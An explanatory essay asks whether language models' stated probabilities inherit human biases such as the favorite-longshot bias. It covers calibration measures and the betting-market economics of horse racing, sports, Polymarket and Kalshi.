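# Do language models inherit human errors about very likely and very unlikely events?

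## Stated probabilities, calibration and what inheritance would mean

A language model can answer a question about an uncertain event with a probability. Suppose someone asks a model about a thousand unlikely events, and it answers "5%" each time. If ten of the events happen, the right number for the group was 1%, and anyone who bought insurance against these events at the model's odds paid about five times the fair price.

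Bettors appear to make a similar error. Under the *favorite-longshot bias*, betting prices are too high for unlikely outcomes (longshots) and too low for likely ones (favorites). Bets on longshots therefore earn a lower average return than bets on favorites. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, trace this pattern to research from the 1940s. Economists still argue over whether bettors misjudge the odds or knowingly overpay for the chance of a large win.

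Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers often train them further on people's forecasts, market prices or ratings. The 5% may therefore be an inherited human error. Testing this requires clear definitions, because a language model has more than one kind of probability and "inherited" can mean several things.

### What the number is about

A *stated probability*, also called a verbalized probability, is one that a model writes out as a number in its answer. At each step in generating text, the model also internally computes a probability for every possible next word or word-piece. To find the probability a model assigns to rain tomorrow, a researcher could ask for a percentage, or could ask "Will it rain tomorrow?" and read off the probability of the word "Yes".

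These two methods need not agree, even in a perfect model. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) shows why with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the model merely continues the phrase "the coin landed on", its next-word probabilities should match how often writers use each word there, and writers may mention heads more often than coins land on it. If a user asks for a guess, the best guess is always heads, so a model trained to guess well should put nearly all its probability on "heads". The right answer is 60% only when the user asks for the probability itself. On this view, much of what researchers have reported as overconfidence in next-word probabilities is correct behavior for a model trained to guess well.

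Wagner and Abend do not claim that current models state probabilities well, and the evidence is mixed on whether stated or next-word probabilities are better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached opposite conclusions, and its own experiments show that the result can change with the measuring procedure even when the answers stay the same. A finding about next-word probabilities therefore does not establish the same finding for stated probabilities.

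The probability a model states can be that of an event, or its confidence that its own answer is correct. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, point out that a perfect system would be 100% confident in its answer to a mathematics problem, whereas some uncertainty about tomorrow's weather would remain however much the system knew. Most studies of model confidence use questions with settled answers. For example, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six question sets and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were right.

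The familiar finding that language models are overconfident does not explain the error in the opening case. A model that gives an event a 5% chance is in effect 95% sure that the answer is "no". If "no" is right 99% of the time, the model is *under*confident. If the usual overconfidence carried over to rare events, the model would instead give this event a chance below 1%.

### Calibration, log-odds and scores

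Stated probabilities are *calibrated* when they match how often events happen, so that about 10% of all the events given a 10% probability occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

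Percentages are a poor scale for errors near 0 and 1. Raising the probability of a disaster from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of disasters, while raising it from 50% to 51% changes that number little, yet both are increases of one percentage point. *Log-odds* avoid this problem. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50%, negative below 50% and positive above it. On this scale, the increase from 1% to 2% is 0.70, and the increase from 50% to 51% is 0.04.

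On the log-odds scale a straight line can describe a good deal of miscalibration:

log-odds of the event happening = a + b × stated log-odds

A logistic regression finds the a and b that best fit a set of forecasts and their outcomes. The coefficient b is the *calibration slope*. In the opening case, the stated log-odds are −2.94 (5%) and the correct ones are −4.60 (1%). If the model errs symmetrically, so that events given 95% happen 99% of the time, then a is 0 and b is 4.60/2.94, or about 1.56. A slope above 1 means the stated probabilities were too moderate. With this slope, events given 20% should happen only about 10% of the time. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities were too extreme. If b is 0.6 and a is still 0, events given 5% happen about 15% of the time and events given 95% only about 85%.

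Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, applies the same regression to prediction markets, where a slope above 1 is the favorite-longshot bias. Le notes that the slope can be read this way only if the intercept, a, is close to 0. Suppose that events a model gives 5% happen 1% of the time, and events it gives 95% happen 78% of the time. The slope is then 1 and the intercept about −1.65, and the model overstates the chance of everything. The favorite-longshot bias could produce the same error on the rare events, so showing that a model has this bias requires data on both very unlikely and very likely events.

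Scores combine a forecaster's calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. The *logarithmic score*, in the form used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores 0.05 if the event does not happen and 3.00 if it does. Lower is better for both scores. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score but a Brier score of only 1.

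Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually hold. Accuracy, which only counts right and wrong guesses, lacks this property. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares two forecasters of an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice gives 60% and Bob gives 100%. Both guess "yes", so their accuracy is the same, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

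The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a good deal at the extremes. Stating 5% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. Stating 54% for a fair coin adds the same amount, because the Brier penalty depends only on the size of the gap, which is four points in both cases. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 0.025 and the second about 0.003. A fivefold error in small probabilities can therefore be barely noticeable in a study that reports only Brier scores.

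### Four routes from people to a model

Human probabilities can reach a model through different kinds of data: ordinary text, human forecasts used as training targets, market prices, and people's ratings of answers.

A language model's initial training teaches it to continue text that people have written, including the numbers. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted percentages in several kinds of text and found that 100 was extremely common in newspaper articles, while 50 was far more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. People and models both tend to use round numbers. When Michael and colleagues asked models how likely a guess about a person's lifespan was to be right, 91.4% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5. The share was 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps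 before they answer. A model that writes only multiples of 5 would have to round 1% to 0% or 5%, so rounding alone could produce the error in the opening case, even if the model judged the odds correctly.

Developers can also use human forecasts directly as labels, the target answers in training. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to correct the forecasts of larger ones. Its targets included the outcomes of past questions and the spread of human forecasts on them. Where possible, the forecasts came from Metaculus, a website where users enter their own probabilities. Training on these forecasts could teach the model an error that most forecasters share, though training on the outcomes would tend to reduce it.

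Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, argues for training on market prices because they are a less noisy target than outcomes. In Levy's example, the correct probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but any single roll comes out as 0 or 1, so training on outcomes rewards luck as well as judgment. Levy took the 512 questions with the most trading on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays one dollar if its event happens, and treated the current price as the true probability. The main evaluation also measured closeness to market prices, so a model that reproduced a bias in the prices would score better for doing so. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related objection, that a model trained only on market predictions will have difficulty surpassing them.

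A model can also see market prices when it answers. Yang and colleagues deliberately supply them, along with news, in their forecasting benchmark. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that prices can leak in through search results or training data. Seeing the price has a large effect. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave several models a tool for looking up the Polymarket price and found Brier scores between 0.186 and 0.215, against 0.189 for the market itself. They call this price-copying, and withhold the price when they want to measure forecasting. An error copied from a visible price should disappear when the price is removed, which makes it much easier to detect than an error learned in training.

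The last route is through people's preferences among answers, which contain no probabilities. During *post-training*, the training that follows the initial training on text, developers often have people compare answers and then adjust the model to produce the kind they prefer. If raters prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. In their review, Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which reward models, the programs that learn to predict human ratings, scored hedged statements below plain ones. It is less clear whether this makes the model's stated probabilities less accurate. They also cite an earlier finding that training on human ratings made next-word probabilities worse calibrated but stated probabilities better calibrated.

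### Three claims in one

A model inherits a human distortion if the human source is distorted, the model's error has the same shape, and the source caused that error. Each condition can be true without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

We can test whether a source is distorted by comparing people's judgments with outcomes, without using a language model. The result can depend on how the data are grouped. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots on Polymarket lost money when every contract counted equally, but made money when related contracts were first grouped by event.

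Comparing shape requires looking at the whole scale, since a model can match people in one respect and differ from them in another. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", and compared the results with a summary of 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. But they gave "possible" about 51% on average, where people gave about 37%, and they tended to give "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 15 points less than 100. The models showed a weaker version of this pattern, with a total about 4 points less than 100.

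Even a perfect match in shape would not establish the cause, because different processes can produce the same curve. Suppose a model has an internal estimate of 1% and its written answers vary at random around it. The answers can fall by at most one percentage point but can rise by up to 99, so their average will tend to lie above 1%. Near 99% the reverse happens. Random variation can therefore produce a pattern that looks like the favorite-longshot bias even if the model did not learn it from people.

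Michael and colleagues asked language models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favor the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. This would apply to any forecaster with noisy confidence, regardless of what it had read.

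Evidence about cause has to come from training. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) estimated which training examples most influenced the confidence that open models stated. For OLMo2-13B, examples that resembled only the wording of the confidence request and the number given tended to have more influence than examples about the subject of the question. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the opposite was true. This suggests that some models learn ways of talking about confidence separately from any grounds for it. But the method estimates influence from the model's gradients, without retraining the model with the examples removed, and the authors acknowledge that such estimates can predict the effect of retraining poorly.

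The general claim also can't be tested until someone names the source of the inherited error, because human errors take two opposite forms. Betting prices with the favorite-longshot bias are too moderate, which puts their calibration slope above 1. People's confidence in their own answers is typically too extreme, which puts the slope below 1. A model that states 5% could therefore fit "the model inherits human miscalibration" whether the events happen 1% or 15% of the time. Naming "the market" as the source may not be enough either, since Le found slopes well above 1 for most political contracts and below 1 for weather contracts in their last two days. A model that learned from both prices and confidence ratings could also end up with a slope close to 1 because the two inherited errors cancelled out, so good overall calibration would not rule out inheritance.

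## How betting economists separate a taste for longshots from misjudged odds

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) tests whether bettors misjudge longshots or knowingly overpay for them. It fits each explanation to simple bets on which horse will win, then checks how well it predicts the prices of more complicated bets on the same races.

### Returns on favorites and longshots

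At odds of 4/1, a winning $1 bet returns the dollar plus a $4 profit. American tracks use *parimutuel* betting: the track pools the money bet on a race, keeps a share called the take, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. The odds are therefore set by the bets rather than by a bookmaker, and a horse's odds get lower as bettors put more money on it.

Snowberg and Wolfers used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Someone who bet on the favorite in every race would have lost 5.5% of the money staked. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. Bets on horses picked at random lost 23%, more than the share tracks usually keep, because random picks include longshots far more often than the public's bets do.

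Snowberg and Wolfers found the pattern in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones, although bookmakers set the odds in Britain. It also appears in American data going back to a 1949 study by the psychologist R. M. Griffith. The few known exceptions come from Hong Kong and Japan. The bias may have lasted because nobody could have profited from it with a simple rule. In all the data Snowberg and Wolfers examined, even bets on extreme favorites lost a little money on average.

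### Two models that fit the same prices

Both explanations can be written as a model of one typical bettor, who must find every horse in the race equally attractive at the final odds. Otherwise bettors would move money to the better bets and shorten their odds.

In the *risk-love* model, the bettor knows each horse's true probability of winning, p, and gets utility U(O) from a win at odds of O/1. Two horses A and B are equally attractive when

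p_A × U(O_A) = p_B × U(O_B)

Snowberg and Wolfers set the utility of a lost bet to 0 and the utility of not betting to 1. If a bettor is indifferent between betting and not betting, the utility of winning at odds of O/1 is U(O) = 1/p, where p is the chance of winning. If bets on horses at exactly 100/1 lose 61% of the money staked, those horses win about once in 259 races, so U(100) is 259. For a bettor who cared only about money, U(100) would be 101. A risk-loving bettor accepts bad odds because a large win is worth more to them than its dollar value.

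In the *misperception* model, the bettor cares only about expected money but acts on a distorted probability, π(p). The function π is a *probability weighting function*: it takes the true probability and returns the one the bettor acts on. Two horses are equally attractive when

π(p_A) × (O_A + 1) = π(p_B) × (O_B + 1) = 1

so π(p) = 1/(O + 1). The horse that wins once in 259 races now sells at 100/1 because bettors act as though it won once in 101.

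Snowberg and Wolfers also adjusted the odds for the take and found that a standard one-parameter curve fits the resulting weights closely:

π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.928)

This curve turns a 1% chance into 1.6%, a 50% chance into 49%, and a 99% chance into 98.6%. This distortion is much milder than that of a language model that outputs "5%" for events that happen 1% of the time.

Data on win bets can't show whether bettors have a taste for longshots or misjudge their chances. The data contain only one relationship, between a horse's odds and how often horses at those odds win, and each model has one free curve that can be fitted to it. An economist can therefore explain any such data perfectly with either a utility function, which represents taste, or a weighting function, which represents misjudged chances.

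A researcher can choose between the two explanations by assuming something about the shape of the curves, but the answer may then depend on the assumption. Snowberg and Wolfers cite two earlier studies that used only win bets and reached opposite conclusions. In 2000 Bruno Jullien and Bernard Salanié favored an explanation based on perception, and in 2007 Amit Gandhi favored one based on preferences.

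Jullien and Salanié (2005) conclude in *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* that their data on 34,443 British races cannot show whether bettors misjudge the odds or enjoy some bets more than others. A risk-loving utility function explained the prices of most horses but underestimated heavy favorites' chances of winning. A model that weighted gains and losses separately did better. In that model, bettors judged the chance of winning almost correctly but gave too much weight to the chance of losing, especially when it was around 20%, which made favorites less attractive. But the same equation also describes a bettor who judges every probability correctly and gets an extra thrill that depends on the horse's chance of winning.

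### The test on compound bets

Tracks also sell bets on more than one horse. An *exacta* pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order, a *quinella* if the bettor names them in either order, and a *trifecta* if the bettor names the first three in the right order. Once economists have estimated the utility function and the weighting function from win bets, neither model has anything left to adjust, so each implies a specific price for these bets.

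Take an exacta on A to win and B to come second. The risk-loving bettor multiplies the true probabilities of the two steps and looks at the total payoff. The misperceiving bettor distorts the probability of each step and then multiplies. If the exacta's odds are E/1, and O_B|A stands for the odds on B coming second once A has won, the models give

risk-love: U(E) = U(O_A) × U(O_B|A)

misperception: E + 1 = (O_A + 1) × (O_B|A + 1)

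An exacta, a bet on which horse will finish first and which second, is usually a longshot even when neither horse is. The risk-love model therefore predicts that bettors will overpay for it, as they do for any longshot. The misperception model predicts that they will overpay only if they misjudge the chance that the first horse wins or the chance that the second horse then finishes second.

Suppose A's odds are 4/1 and B's are 9/1. The misperceiving bettor acts as though A wins with probability 1/5, or 0.2, and B with probability 1/10, or 0.1. If A wins, B has only the rest of the field to beat for second place, so a standard formula raises its chance to 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125. The exacta "A then B" therefore has a probability of 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025, or 1 in 40, and its odds should be 39/1. For "B then A", the second step is 0.2/(1 − 0.1) = 0.222 and the product is 0.0222, or 1 in 45, so the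 odds should be 44/1. Both figures match the average odds in the data.

The risk-love model predicts shorter odds, roughly 33/1 and 36/1, when the same calculation uses the exponential utility function that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to win bets.

They repeated the comparison for every race with a recorded payout. The errors below are average differences between predicted and actual prices, as a percentage of the actual price.

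| Bet | Number of bets | Risk-love error | Misperception error | Misperception closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% of bets |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% of bets |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% of bets |

The misperception model predicts prices better each time, narrowly for quinellas and by a wide margin for trifectas, which have the most steps. It still predicts individual prices poorly, with an average error of 28%. Snowberg and Wolfers note that when the horses' odds are long, the prices show clear patterns that neither model explains.

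The formula for second place could also be wrong. A heavy favorite that fails to win may have been injured, which would also make it unlikely to come second. When Snowberg and Wolfers replaced the formula with the frequencies at which horses actually came second, the misperception model's error fell to 24.4% on exactas and 49.0% on trifectas, compared with 33.7% and 98.0% for the risk-love model.

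Their most demanding test compared exactas with quinellas. The prices of the two bets imply a probability that horse A beat horse B, given that they took the first two places. Under the fitted risk-love model, a quinella at the example's average odds of 20/1 has a true probability of about 4.0%, and an exacta on A then B at 39/1 has one of about 1.8%. The model therefore implies that A finished ahead in only 44% of such finishes, even though it was the favored horse.

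The data include exacta payouts only for the winning combination. When B wins, the available exacta odds are 44/1, and the same calculation gives A a 63% chance of having come first. The risk-love model thus gives the favored horse a lower chance in the races it won than in the races it lost. Across 60,288 races, its predictions were negatively related to the results, with a regression coefficient of −0.59, compared with 0.63 for the misperception model.

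### What the test leaves open

The result depends on how bettors judge a compound bet. Under the fitted weighting function, a bettor who treats the exacta as a single gamble with a 2.5% chance of winning perceives that chance as about 3.5%. A bettor who distorts 20% and 12.5% separately and then multiplies the results gets about 2.9%. Snowberg and Wolfers show that if bettors first reduce the compound bet to a simple one, the misperception model predicts the same prices as the risk-love model. Their test therefore rejects any explanation in which only the overall chance and the payoff matter, including misperception of the overall chance. They cite laboratory evidence that people tend to judge the steps separately.

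Calling the distortion a "misperception" also goes beyond what the data can show. Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that in some theories of choice the weighting function is itself a preference. A bettor may know that a horse has a 1% chance and still bet as if the chance were 1.6%. Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019) adopt this reading in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, assuming that bettors know the true probabilities but may weight them in any way. In more than 25,000 American races, models without such weighting fit badly, and the best models relied mainly on distorted probabilities. Charpin likewise finds that weighting explains French bets from 2013 to 2015 better than a utility function alone. These studies strengthen the case for a curved weighting function, but they don't show that bettors hold wrong beliefs.

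Team sports allow a more direct check on bettors' beliefs, because bookmakers sell two kinds of bet on the same game. A *moneyline* bet pays if a team wins, with long odds for underdogs and short odds for favorites. A *spread* bet gives the underdog a head start in points, chosen so that a bet on either team has about a 50% chance of paying off. If bettors overrated weak teams, both kinds of bet should return less on average for underdogs than for favorites.

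Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020), in *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, compared moneyline and spread bets on 36,609 professional and college basketball and football games. Moneyline bets on the biggest underdogs lost 22.6%, and those on the biggest favorites lost 0.5%. Spread bets on the same games lost between 2.8% and 6.3% in every group, with no sign of the favorite-longshot bias. Moskowitz and Vasudevan infer that the market estimates the difference between teams correctly and that bettors prefer bets that resemble lottery tickets, and they present this as a challenge to Snowberg and Wolfers.

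The challenge is weaker than it looks, because the spread bets rule out only a mistaken view of how good the teams are. Someone can correctly expect a 12-point defeat and still overestimate how often a team in that position wins. A weighting function like the one fitted to horse races would barely affect bets with a 50% chance of winning but would distort those with a 10% chance, which is the pattern in the games. Moskowitz and Vasudevan themselves get a good fit from a model with probability weighting, which they class as a preference. Much of the dispute is over whether the weighting function describes what bettors believe or what they like, and betting prices alone can't show which.

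### Biased prices from bettors who are mostly right

A market can also overprice longshots when most of its bettors have neither a taste for risk nor distorted probabilities. The economist Mukhtar Ali proposed in 1977 that disagreement among bettors could be enough to cause this.

Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, give an example with two outcomes whose true probabilities are 0.9% and 99.1%. A hundred bettors have one dollar each. Ninety-nine of them know the probabilities and bet on the favorite. The other thinks the longshot's chance is above 1% and bets on it, so the longshot attracts 1% of the money. A contract that pays $1 if the longshot wins therefore costs 1 cent but is worth only 0.9 cents, and the buyer loses 10% on average. Longshots tend to be overpriced in this way even when most bettors know the true probabilities, because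 a few optimists are enough to push the price of an unlikely outcome too high.

Gandhi and Serrano-Padial fitted a version of this model to 176,652 North American races from 2003 to 2006. In the best fit, about 70% of bettors had almost correct beliefs and about 30% had widely scattered ones. The model explained win prices better than a love of risk or prospect theory, the psychological theory that the weighting function comes from.

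They then compared *maiden* races, for horses that have never won, with other races, mostly run at the same tracks on the same days. Bettors know less about maidens. The most extreme longshots returned about 5 cents per dollar in maiden races and 45 cents in the others. The disagreement model could explain this gap with nearly the same mix of bettors and more scattered beliefs in maiden races. Risk-love and prospect theory could explain it only if people's tastes or weighting functions changed from one race to the next.

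This is good evidence against a fixed human distortion as the whole explanation. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) also finds that the size of the bias differs between tracks, and that at some tracks favorites and longshots earn the same average return. But Gandhi and Serrano-Padial used only win bets, so they did not test their model on the exactas that the risk-love model failed to price. Moskowitz and Vasudevan also found a larger share of bets on extreme underdogs than on moderate ones, which is hard to explain by disagreement alone, since fewer people should hold the more extreme belief.

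Private information can produce the bias even if every bettor reasons perfectly. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, consider bettors who bet at the same time, so they can't adjust their bets after seeing the final odds. Suppose the public thinks two horses are equally good, and ten bettors each have an independent tip that is right 60% of the time. Seven bet on A and three on B. The betting odds then imply that A has a 70% chance of winning. But A has four more tips than B, which multiplies its odds of winning by (0.6/0.4)^4, or about 5, so its true chance is about 84% and the favorite is underpriced.

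The bias reverses if the tips are poor. If tips are right only 52% of the time, the same seven-to-three split gives A a true chance of about 58%, so the pool's 70% is too extreme. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010) links the direction and size of the bias to the ratio of private information to noise. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues, 2025) found that Japanese horses whose odds shortened at the last minute earned better returns. This gives the mechanism some support, since it is what one would expect if informed bettors placed their bets too late for others to respond.

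A related argument applies to prediction markets, where people can see the price while they trade. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, assume that traders start with different beliefs and can invest only limited sums. In their model, the price moves less than new information warrants, and the gap widens as traders disagree more. Prices therefore stay too close to the middle, which is the favorite-longshot bias.

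Where bookmakers set the odds, they may cause the bias themselves. Hyun Song Shin argued in the early 1990s that bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves against insiders, since a well-informed bet at 50/1 costs them far more than one at 2/1. *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2025) disputes the size of this effect, arguing that if ordinary bettors are right on average, adding a few insiders changes the relative prices of favorites and longshots very little. *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* offers another explanation, which combines disagreement among gamblers with bookmakers' dislike of risk. Neither account can explain the American parimutuel data, which involve no bookmaker.

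Snowberg and Wolfers argue that their evidence from compound bets also counts against Ali's and Shin's theories, provided bettors judge an exacta by its overall chance. But their own preferred model assumes they don't. Both a fixed weighting function and disagreement among bettors could be at work. So far, the weighting function fits compound bets best but has trouble explaining maiden races. Disagreement explains maiden races but hasn't been tested on compound bets.

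### When a model reads a price as a probability

A language model trained on prices learns the same wrong probability whichever of these explanations is right. The horse at 100/1 that wins once in 259 races has a true probability of 0.39%. To get a training target, a developer would convert the odds to 1/101, or 0.99%, and might remove a take of 18% to get 0.81%. A model that learns this target will state about twice the true probability.

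If the risk-love explanation is right, all the bettors knew the chance was 0.39%, not 0.81%, and paid extra for the excitement. The model would then have turned their taste for risk into a wrong probability. An insurance premium based on its answer would include the extra amount bettors paid for excitement, which has no place in the price of insurance. Under the disagreement explanation, most bettors also knew the right number. The model would have copied a human error of judgment only if the misperception explanation is right and misperception means that bettors held mistaken beliefs.

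Levy's method treats Polymarket prices as true probabilities, so it carries this risk to the extent that those prices are biased. Averaging over many traders doesn't remove the risk. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that when traders dislike risk and disagree, prices equal their average belief only if they all have logarithmic utility of wealth. Otherwise, prices can be systematically above or below that average, even if the average is correct.

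The explanations predict different results for a model trained on published forecasts instead of betting prices. Forecasters with no money at stake have no payoff to attract them to longshots, so if the bias in prices comes from taste, their stated probabilities should be free of it, and so should a model trained on them. If people misjudge small probabilities, the error should appear in both forecasts and prices. If a model overestimates the chance of rare events after training on prices but not after training on forecasts, that would suggest the bias comes from something in the market other than a general human error of judgment.

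A developer who only wants to correct the prices of win bets can ignore the dispute, because the adjustment comes from comparing odds with results and is the same whichever explanation is right. The cause matters when the developer applies that adjustment to a different kind of bet. Applying an adjustment learned from horses at 39/1 to exactas at 39/1 would repeat the risk-love model's error and lower the probability too far.

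## What errors the human sources contain

To recognize an error that a model has copied from people, a researcher needs to know what the human error looks like. Racetrack odds show one pattern of error, but developers who train models on prices are more likely to use prediction markets, where a price of 5 cents corresponds to a stated probability of 5%. The errors in these prices vary with the subject, the time left before the market resolves and the counting method. People who state probabilities without betting make different errors.

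### Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe matched 588 million Polymarket trades, made between November 2022 and March 2026, with the outcomes of the events. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had kept the contract until the end. Purchases below 10 cents would have lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more would have earned 0.83 cents per dollar. The estimate for purchases below 10 cents is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8 cents.

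The 19% loss on longshot contracts comes from a tiny error in price. Buyers spent $273.6 million on 23.4 billion contracts, an average of 1.169 cents each. The contracts paid out about 0.94 cents on average, a shortfall of 0.226 cents, or 19.3% of the price. At a price of 50 cents, the same shortfall would have cost buyers less than half a percent.

Someone who read these prices as probabilities would have estimated 1.17% when the right answer was 0.94%, a much smaller error than estimating 5% when the right answer is 1%.

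Giving every contract equal weight reduces the longshot loss to 6.3 cents per dollar, and giving every event equal weight turns it into a gain of 4.1 cents. One event can include many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Events with more than 25 contracts make up less than 1% of events with longshot purchases but supply 15% of the contracts. Their longshots lost 34% on average, compared with 2% for longshots in events with a single contract. Developers face the same choice when they build a training set, because a set that includes every candidate in every election contains a different error from a set with one question per event.

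The direction of the error can depend on the measure. When each contract is weighted equally, longshots lost money on average but won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and wins 0.5% of the time, while another costs 9 cents and wins 10% of the time. The first loses 50% and the second gains 11%, so the average return is about −19%. But the first wins half a point less often than its price implies and the second wins a full point more often, so on average the prices are too low. Bettors care about the return, but a model that learns prices as probabilities copies the errors in the prices.

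Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured those errors in narrow price bands, again giving each contract equal weight. Below 10 cents, the error never exceeded 0.53 points. It was largest in the middle of the price range. Contracts in the band starting at 35 cents won 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and those in the band starting at 60 cents won 7.3 points more often. At 95 cents and above, contracts won 0.1 to 1.1 points more often than their prices implied.

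Much of this contrast disappears in log-odds, where a fall from 37.5% to 31.6% is a change of 0.26 and a fall from 2% to 1.5% is one of 0.29. The more important difference is that the errors have a consistent direction above 4 cents but not below. Contracts won too rarely in every band from 4 to 50 cents and too often in every band from 50 cents up. Polymarket prices therefore have the favorite-longshot bias over most of their range but show little sign of it among the least likely events, which matter most for a test of rare-event probabilities.

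Sports contracts, which make up about half of the total, don't show the bias. Sports longshots gained 2.4% when each contract is weighted equally and 18.1% per dollar spent, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The bias is clearest in politics and crypto. On the same two measures, political longshots lost 16% and 46%, and crypto longshots lost 15% and 13%.

### Testing the explanations on traders' accounts

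Polymarket's records also show which account made each purchase. If a taste for longshots explains the losses, some people should keep buying longshots and bear much of those losses. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts by how far the share of their money spent on longshots over six months exceeded the share their other trading would predict. The top tenth made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, so some traders have a lasting preference for longshots.

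But these traders lost 22.0% on their longshots, and everyone else lost 20.3%. They accounted for 22.6% of the losses, less than their share of the spending. This counts against the idea that a small group of longshot enthusiasts causes the bias. It doesn't rule out a mild taste for longshots that almost all bettors share, which is closer to the assumption in the risk-love model.

The misperception explanation predicts the right direction of error from 4 cents upward. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe object that it should work best near 0 and 1, where the errors are smallest, and that a general flaw in human judgment should also affect sports. The sports objection is stronger, because a weighting function leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so its errors in percentage points have to shrink near the ends. The curve Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to horse races differs from the true probability by 0.6 points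 at 1% and by no more than about 2 points anywhere. It is compatible with the small errors in the tail, but not with the seven-point error near 60 cents.

Inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided accounts into five groups by experience, every group lost between 22% and 44% on longshots. Disagreement among bettors would fit these results, since a different set of optimists could push up the price in each market. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not test this explanation.

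### Kalshi and the pull of "yes"

Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, shows a stronger bias at low prices. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected daily prices for 46,282 contracts between 2021 and April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average after fees, while buyers of those above 50 cents made a small profit. The straight line fitted to these profits implies that 5-cent contracts won about 3.4% of the time and 95-cent contracts about 96.5%, which corresponds to a calibration slope of roughly 1.13. The line fails at more extreme prices, since at 1 cent it implies a negative chance of winning.

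Timing may partly explain why the losses are larger than on Polymarket. The sample includes the last trade before each market closed, and cheap contracts did especially badly on the final day.

Every Kalshi trade has a *maker*, who posts an offer, and a *taker*, who accepts it. Takers lost 31% on the average contract and makers 10%, and both lost heavily on cheap ones. Bürgi and colleagues argue that disagreement alone can't produce this result. If people were right on average, makers should profit from trading with takers, whose beliefs are more extreme. Their model therefore assumes that the average belief lies partway between the true probability and 50%, and it fits the data best when beliefs move 6% to 12% of that distance. At 9%, the average belief about an event with a 1% chance is

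0.01 + 0.09 × (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.054

or 5.4%. This is close to the error of a model that says 5% for events that happen 1% of the time. But the number depends heavily on the assumed formula. Bürgi and colleagues matched average returns in ten price bands, so everything from 1 to 10 cents counted as a single band, and the fit says little about beliefs at exactly 1%. They also assumed that people disagree by the same number of percentage points about rare events as about even chances. They acknowledge that this assumption is why the version without biased beliefs predicts the largest profits for makers on cheap contracts, the reverse of what happened.

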